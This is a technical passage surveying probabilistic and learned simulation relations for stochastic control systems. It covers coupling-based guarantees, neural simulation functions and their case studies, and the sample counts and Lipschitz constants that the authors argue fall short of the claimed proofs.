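Subtracting γ gives an unnecessarily low guarantee when the task may end early or is unlikely to succeed. In *Automata-based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems*, Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) instead compute the guarantee backwards from the last step. At each step until the task is complete, they multiply the expected probability of success by 1 − δ. Whenever the simple model's output is within ε of several regions, they assume that the real output lies in the least favourable one, so they don't need to tighten the task beforehand.

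Suppose δ is 0.01, the deadline is step 100, and the simple model always finishes by step 10. Subtracting γ for the whole period guarantees only about 37 percent, while multiplying guarantees 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Here one could move the deadline to step 10 instead, but the backward computation also handles tasks whose finishing time varies.

Multiplication requires a stronger assumption about the coupling. Suppose the simple model succeeds with probability 0.3 in a single step, and δ is 0.1. If the coupling fails only when the simple model succeeds, the remaining probability of success is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, as with subtraction. Zhong and colleagues therefore require the probability of failure to be at most δ whichever next state the simple model reaches. Then at least 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27 remains. They note that existing methods for constructing these relations already meet this requirement.

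Their systems also have an opponent, who chooses an input after seeing the controller's. In a running example, a model with one variable replaces a model with three, and the output must stay within certain limits for 20 steps. With δ = 0.001, the precision ε is 0.1509, and the states remain paired for all 20 steps with probability at least 98 percent. The same noise drives both models, so only the part of it that affects them differently adds to ε.

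Two papers from 2025 build on the same kind of lifting. *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* applies relations with the two tolerances to multi-agent systems. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* adapts lifted relations to random systems that are themselves uncertain.

### Unlimited time

For any fixed δ > 0, (1 − δ)^N goes to zero as N grows, so the lower bound eventually becomes useless. In *Bisimilar stochastic systems*, Tkachev likewise obtains error guarantees mostly for finite periods and develops separate methods for other tasks.

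Sometimes no method could do better. In the example with constant noise, the noise-free model can stay within 0.5 of zero forever. The full model has zero probability of doing so under any controller, because at every step the noise has at least a one in two million chance of pushing it out.

A guarantee can hold for all time when δ is zero. For contracting systems, δ is zero if the noise is bounded, or if the same unbounded noise acts on both models and its effects on them differ by a bounded amount. A stochastic simulation function also covers all time, but it requires noise that fades. A later paper with the same main title, *Approximations of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* by Zamani, Rungger and Mohajerin Esfahani (2015), uses a weaker function that is easier to compute for systems with inputs, but its bounds on the probability of meeting a goal cover only a limited period.

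Another possibility is an absorbing set, a region that a run cannot leave after entering it. Suppose a robot docks within 100 steps with probability 0.99, and after docking the two models stay within ε forever. If δ is 0.0001, the states remain paired for the first 100 steps with probability 0.99, so the outputs stay within ε for all time with probability at least 0.98. Tkachev and Abate use absorbing sets to split questions about unlimited time into two easier problems, and apply this method to find stochastic simulation functions.

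Goals that tolerate occasional errors need a much weaker guarantee. In another building example from Haesaert and colleagues, ε is 0.16 degrees and δ is 0.073. The guaranteed probability that the states remain paired for all 200 steps is less than one in a million. The recovery rule resets the simple model to a paired state after each failure, so the expected number of failures is at most about 15, and the published run had four. If such a reset is always possible, the expected share of steps with a failure never exceeds δ, however long the system runs. This bound is enough for a goal such as low average discomfort, but not for a limit that the temperature must never cross.

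The typical error at any given time can also stay small forever. In the example with constant noise, the root-mean-square error never exceeds 0.115 if the models start together, even though the error in every run eventually exceeds any fixed bound. If a reward changes by at most 1 when the output changes by 1, its average over any period differs between the models by at most 0.115 in expectation.

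*Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui et al., 2026) derives tighter bounds of this kind for networks. It bounds the expected qth power of the difference between a noisy system and its noise-free version. An earlier bound based on Lyapunov functions required q to be at least 2, but the new bound also covers q = 1, the expected difference itself.

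They assume bounded noise. Under this assumption, a contracting system with constant noise also has a fixed ε, but the expected error can be much smaller. For example, if each step multiplies the error by 0.9 and adds noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the error can reach almost 1, but its root-mean-square value stays below 0.14.

Saharsh and colleagues build a finite model of each part of the network and prove a relation in both directions between the whole noisy system and the combined finite models. They test the method on temperature control in a ten-room building and on rings of six to fourteen rooms. Beyond a small number of rooms, it is much faster than building a single model of the whole system, which fails for more than ten rooms.

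## Simulation functions learned from data

The methods described so far mostly derive simulation functions from the equations of both models. Engineers often have only a simulator that they can start in any state and run for one step, or equations too complex for these methods. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using data instead. Indirect methods fit a model to the data and analyse that model, so their conclusions depend on the model's error, which is hard to quantify for nonlinear systems. Direct methods search for a simulation function using the data without fitting a model, but they have to draw conclusions about states that do not occur in the data.

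### Training a relation and an interface

Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) learn the simulation function V directly in *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*. They start with simulators of a simple model that has a controller and a full model that needs one, then train one neural network for V and another for the interface. The interface is meant to work with any controller for the simple model, so they don't have to specify the controller's goal. Earlier work such as *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) instead learns the simple model itself.

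Nadali and colleagues use a classifier with values between 0 and 1 as V, because the usual definition made training numerically unstable. Two states are related if V is at least 0.5 and their outputs are within ε, so a high V means a good match, the reverse of the usual convention.

They lay one grid over the pairs of states whose outputs are within ε, and another over the simple model's inputs. With two safety margins η and γ, the networks must meet four conditions at the grid points:

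1. Every initial state of the simple model has an initial state of the full model with V ≥ 0.5 + η.
2. If the next outputs are less than ε − γ apart, V ≥ 0.5 + η.
3. If the next outputs are at least ε − γ apart, V < 0.5 − η.
4. From a pair with V ≥ 0.5 + η, the next step raises V by at least η.

The loss for V has four terms. Three push V toward 1 at initial pairs that violate condition 1, at the pairs in condition 2, and at the successors of the pairs in condition 4. The fourth pushes V toward 0 at the pairs in condition 3. The interface has its own loss, the difference between the next outputs of related pairs. Training switches between the two networks every 500 rounds and ends only when all conditions hold. If it never ends, a suitable relation may still exist.

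Condition 4 is too strong as published. In the first case study η is 0.3, so V would have to rise from at least 0.8 to at least 1.1, but V cannot exceed 1. A smaller η doesn't help, because no step from the pair with the highest V can increase it. The proof only needs V to stay far enough above 0.5 after the step, and training with the loss also pushes V towards this. A value of 0.54 would be enough in the first case study and 0.62 in the second, but the published results don't include the trained networks' values.

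### From grid points to all states

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its argument by a distance r changes its value by at most L·r. Nadali and colleagues assume known Lipschitz constants for both models and compute upper bounds for the two networks. If every pair of states is within r of a grid point, three validity conditions extend the result to all pairs:

- V changes by at most η over a distance r, so a pair is related exactly when its nearest grid point has V ≥ 0.5 + η.
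- The difference between the next outputs changes by at most γ over this distance. It is below ε − γ at the grid point, so it is at most ε at the pair itself.
- The value of V after the next step changes by no more than the margin that condition 4 provides, so the next pair is related too.

Similar terms account for the distance between an input and its nearest grid point. In the first case study, r is 0.001 and V has Lipschitz constant 23, so V changes by at most 0.023, less than η = 0.3. The difference between the next outputs changes by about 0.002, while γ is 0.016.

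### The cost of covering the state set

Suppose a function g must be at most 0 in every state, and its Lipschitz constant is 10. If g is at most −0.1 at a sample, it is at most 0 everywhere within 0.01 of that sample. A proof for all states therefore needs such a sample within 0.01 of every state. An interval of length 1 needs 50 samples, since each covers a length of 0.02.

In n dimensions, the grid needs 50ⁿ samples if distance is the largest difference in any one variable. Euclidean distance requires a finer grid, because a cell's corners are √n times as far from its centre as its sides are.

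| Dimensions | Largest difference | Euclidean distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 660,000 |
| 6 | 16 billion | 3.5 trillion |
| 8 | 39 trillion | 170,000 trillion |

Since V depends on pairs of states, n is the total number of state variables in the two models, and the inputs add more dimensions. Doubling the margin halves the number of samples per dimension but makes the conditions harder to meet. Nadali and colleagues name this exponential growth as a limitation of their method and suggest using properties such as monotonicity to reduce it.

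### Two case studies

In the first case study, the simple car is described by its two position coordinates and its heading, and it always moves at speed 1. The full car also has a speed and a steering angle, which its inputs change. The output is the car's position. In the second case study, the simple system is a pendulum with one joint, and the full system is a simplified pendulum with two. The output is the angle and angular velocity of the first joint. Nadali and colleagues trained both pairs of networks on a single graphics card.

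| | Car | Pendulum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variables, simple and full model | 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 |
| Precision ε | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Grid spacing | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| Reported number of samples | 50 million | 1.5 million |
| Samples needed at this spacing | 4·10²¹ | 880 million |
| Training time | 20 minutes | 12 hours |

The last two sample counts do not match. The number needed follows from the published state sets and includes only pairs whose outputs are within ε. For the car, even the largest spacing the validity conditions would allow, about 0.0145, requires more than 500 trillion samples. The reported samples therefore cannot establish either relation for all states.

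The published Lipschitz constants of the interfaces raise another problem. For the pendulum the constant is 0.0517, so changing the simple model's input from −1 to 1 changes the full model's input by at most 0.103. After one step, the full model's angular velocities under these two inputs differ by at most 0.031, while the simple model's differ by 0.182. So from any starting states, at least one of the two inputs leaves the models' velocities more than 0.07 apart, which exceeds ε. Either the constant is a misprint or the interface can't keep the models within ε of each other for every controller.

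The car's interface has a constant of 0.00008, so its commands are almost the same in every situation. If the simple car starts with heading 0, steering fully left for ten steps takes it to a position about 0.44 away from where steering fully right would. The full car would end up in nearly the same place both times, so it would miss one of these positions by at least 0.2, which is ten times ε.

Training could produce such an interface because the loss compares outputs only one step ahead. The full car's next position depends on its current speed and heading, and its inputs affect the position only in later steps. The difference between the next outputs is therefore the same for every interface, so the loss provides no information about how to steer. A loss that compared positions several steps ahead would provide this information.

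Nadali and colleagues also simulate a controller that steers the simple car around an unsafe region and another that keeps the pendulum upright. These runs test how well the full models follow two particular controllers, which is much less than the theorem guarantees.

### Random models

*Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer* (Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2025) extends the method to models with random noise. V is again low when the match is good. At every grid point, V must exceed α(output difference) by at least η, where α is an increasing function. The case studies use α(x) = log(1 + x). The average of V over many simulated next steps must also be at least η + δ below its current value. The margin η allows for the distance between grid points, and δ allows for the error in the average. As with other stochastic simulation functions, the outputs then stay within ε of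 each other for all time with probability at least 1 − V₀/α(ε), where V₀ is the initial value of V.

The guarantees in the four case studies each have a stated confidence of 99 percent. A run counts as a failure if the outputs differed by more than the tolerance.

| System | Variables | Tolerance | Published guarantee | Failures in 10,000 runs | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
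| Car on a line | 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 94.67% | 3 | 4 minutes |
| Car in the plane | 3 and 5 | 1 | 92.87% | 52 | 2 hours |
| Pendulum | 2 and 4 | 0.1 | 85.67% | 867 | 2.5 hours |
| Ship | 3 and 6 | none | none | not reported | not reported |

Covering the ship example's nine dimensions would take too many samples, so Nadali and colleagues show only ten simulated runs. A controller makes the simple ship model visit two regions repeatedly. The software that designed this controller cannot handle the six-variable ship directly, so a learned interface is useful even without a proof. The pendulum example also needs too many samples, because its published spacing of 0.001 would require 10¹⁸ grid points.

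The published probabilities are also higher than the conditions allow. For cars on a line, the published probability applies to starting positions up to 0.01 apart. At that distance, V₀ must be at least log(1.01) + 0.001, or about 0.011. Since α(0.1) = log(1.1), or about 0.095, the guaranteed probability can be at most 88.5 percent. The same calculation gives at most 81.9 percent for the car in the plane and 79.1 percent for the pendulum.

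Requiring V to decrease causes the same difficulty as condition 4 did, because V cannot decrease further at the grid point where it is lowest. One remedy is to let the expected value of V grow by up to c per step. The probability of staying within ε for T steps is then at least 1 − (V₀ + cT)/α(ε), which gives no guarantee over unlimited time.

The pendulum's failures suggest that the time limit matters. Its runs last 2,000 steps in the published plots. If the 10,000 test runs also lasted 2,000 steps and failures continued at the same rate after that, the share of failed runs would pass the published limit of 14.33 percent after about 3,400 steps.

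### Certainty and confidence

Samari and colleagues sort guarantees from data into three kinds. Lipschitz-based guarantees for deterministic models hold with certainty if the Lipschitz bound is correct, the samples are exact and coverage is full. Structural guarantees use a known property of the system, such as monotonicity. Statistical guarantees rely on random samples and hold only with a stated confidence.

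A statistical guarantee needs far fewer samples. Suppose we draw 13,900 pairs of states at random, and a trained V and interface meet the conditions at all of them. If the conditions failed on 0.1 percent of pairs or more, the chance of drawing no failing pair would be at most 0.999¹³⁹⁰⁰, which is less than one in a million. So we can be 99.9999 percent confident that the conditions fail on less than 0.1 percent of pairs. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of state variables. The samples must be drawn after training, since the networks may have been fitted to the pairs used in training.

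The conclusion is also much weaker, because a simulation relation needs the conditions to hold at every pair a run visits, and a controller may steer the system into the remaining 0.1 percent. That percentage refers to the distribution from which we drew the samples, so by itself it does not bound how often a run fails.

The confidence in the stochastic case studies is also statistical, and comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average lies far from the expected value. The inequality applies to one pair of states at a time, so with a million grid points and a 1 percent chance of error at each, about 10,000 of the averages could be wrong.

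Nadali and colleagues also combine 200 random draws from each model of the car moving in the plane into 40,000 pairs and treat these pairs as independent. With 200 independent draws, the inequality guarantees no confidence for this car, even at a single grid point. For the pendulum, with 100 draws from each model, it guarantees 50 percent confidence.

### Optimising a finite model by gradients

*S³* applies gradient-based optimisation to the grid of a finite model. The equations are known, and the full system already includes its controller, which may be a neural network. The method has four steps:

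1. Adjustable parameters set the widths of the grid's intervals. A smooth formula keeps every width positive and makes the widths add up to the size of the region.
2. For each cell, a linear approximation and a bound on its error give a box that contains every possible next state. The finite model may step to any cell that this box touches, so it simulates the full system exactly for every choice of widths.
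3. To estimate the distance in the other direction, the method follows such boxes for a few steps, enlarging them to allow for the grid. It compares them with the run from the centre of the original cell. The size of a box plus its distance from this run indicates how far the finite model can stray.
4. Smooth approximations replace the maximum over steps and cells, and gradient descent adjusts the widths to reduce the result.

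Computing this estimate takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds, compared with 2 to 84 seconds for the reverse distance. On random grids, the correlation between the estimate and the reverse distance is 0.68 to 0.88 for one step and 0.47 to 0.74 for five.

One test uses a vehicle modelled with three variables that avoids an obstacle. The baseline is an earlier method that optimises only the proportions of the cells. The distances cover three steps, and the last row gives the share of suitable starting states for which the finite model is enough to prove that the vehicle reaches its goal safely.

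| | Baseline, 125,000 states | *S³*, 125,000 states | Baseline, 1 million states | *S³*, 1 million states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average reverse distance | 2.28 | 1.93 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Largest reverse distance | 9.41 | 9.97 | 9.10 | 10.15 |
| Share proved | 22.0% | 24.9% | 80.6% | 78.6% |

The optimisation lowers the average but not the largest value, which defines the simulation distance. A lower average can still help, because a proof for one starting state depends only on the cells the system can reach from that state. At the larger size, however, the share of proved states fell slightly.

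### Assumptions and the edge of the region

| Method | Required knowledge | Required data | Region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural relation | Lipschitz bounds for both models | Exact one-step simulations | Bounded, and no run leaves it |
| Stochastic version | The same, and a bound on the variance of V | Repeated random simulations | Bounded, and runs stop at its edge |
| *S³* | Equations with bounded second derivatives | None | A box that no run leaves |

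A Lipschitz bound is easy to get wrong. The published value for the full car is 1.1, but the car's equations give about 1.5 when the speed is 1 and the steering angle is 1 radian. The margins in that example are large enough to absorb the difference. Nadali and colleagues suggest estimating unknown constants from samples. The guarantee then depends on the estimate being right, and samples may miss where the system changes fastest.

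Real measurements also contain errors. If the full model's next output may be off by m, the margin γ must grow by m, and the margins for V must also grow. *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data* (2025) computes an interface and a bound on the output difference directly from noisy data. In an example with a two-variable simple model, the simulated output difference stayed within this bound.

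*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) trains a network to bound the gap between a simulator and the real system for each state and input, and uses Lipschitz continuity to extend the bound beyond the samples. This one-step bound limits the long-run error only if errors from earlier steps shrink over time.

None of these guarantees applies after a run leaves the region. A neural network still returns a value of V there, but nobody has checked the conditions. This happens in the deterministic case study. The simple car moves forward by at least 0.054 per step while its heading stays between −1 and 1 radian, as its state set requires. The region is 8 units long, so every run leaves it within 149 steps, but the published test lasts 1,000 steps.

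If the simple model's output stays inside the region shrunk by ε, the full model's output stays inside the original region. Variables that are not in the output, such as the full car's speed and steering angle, need their own bounds.

For random systems, we can subtract the probability of leaving. If there is a probability of at least 0.93 that the outputs stay close until a run leaves, and a probability of at most 0.05 that the run leaves, then the outputs stay close for all time with probability at least 0.88.
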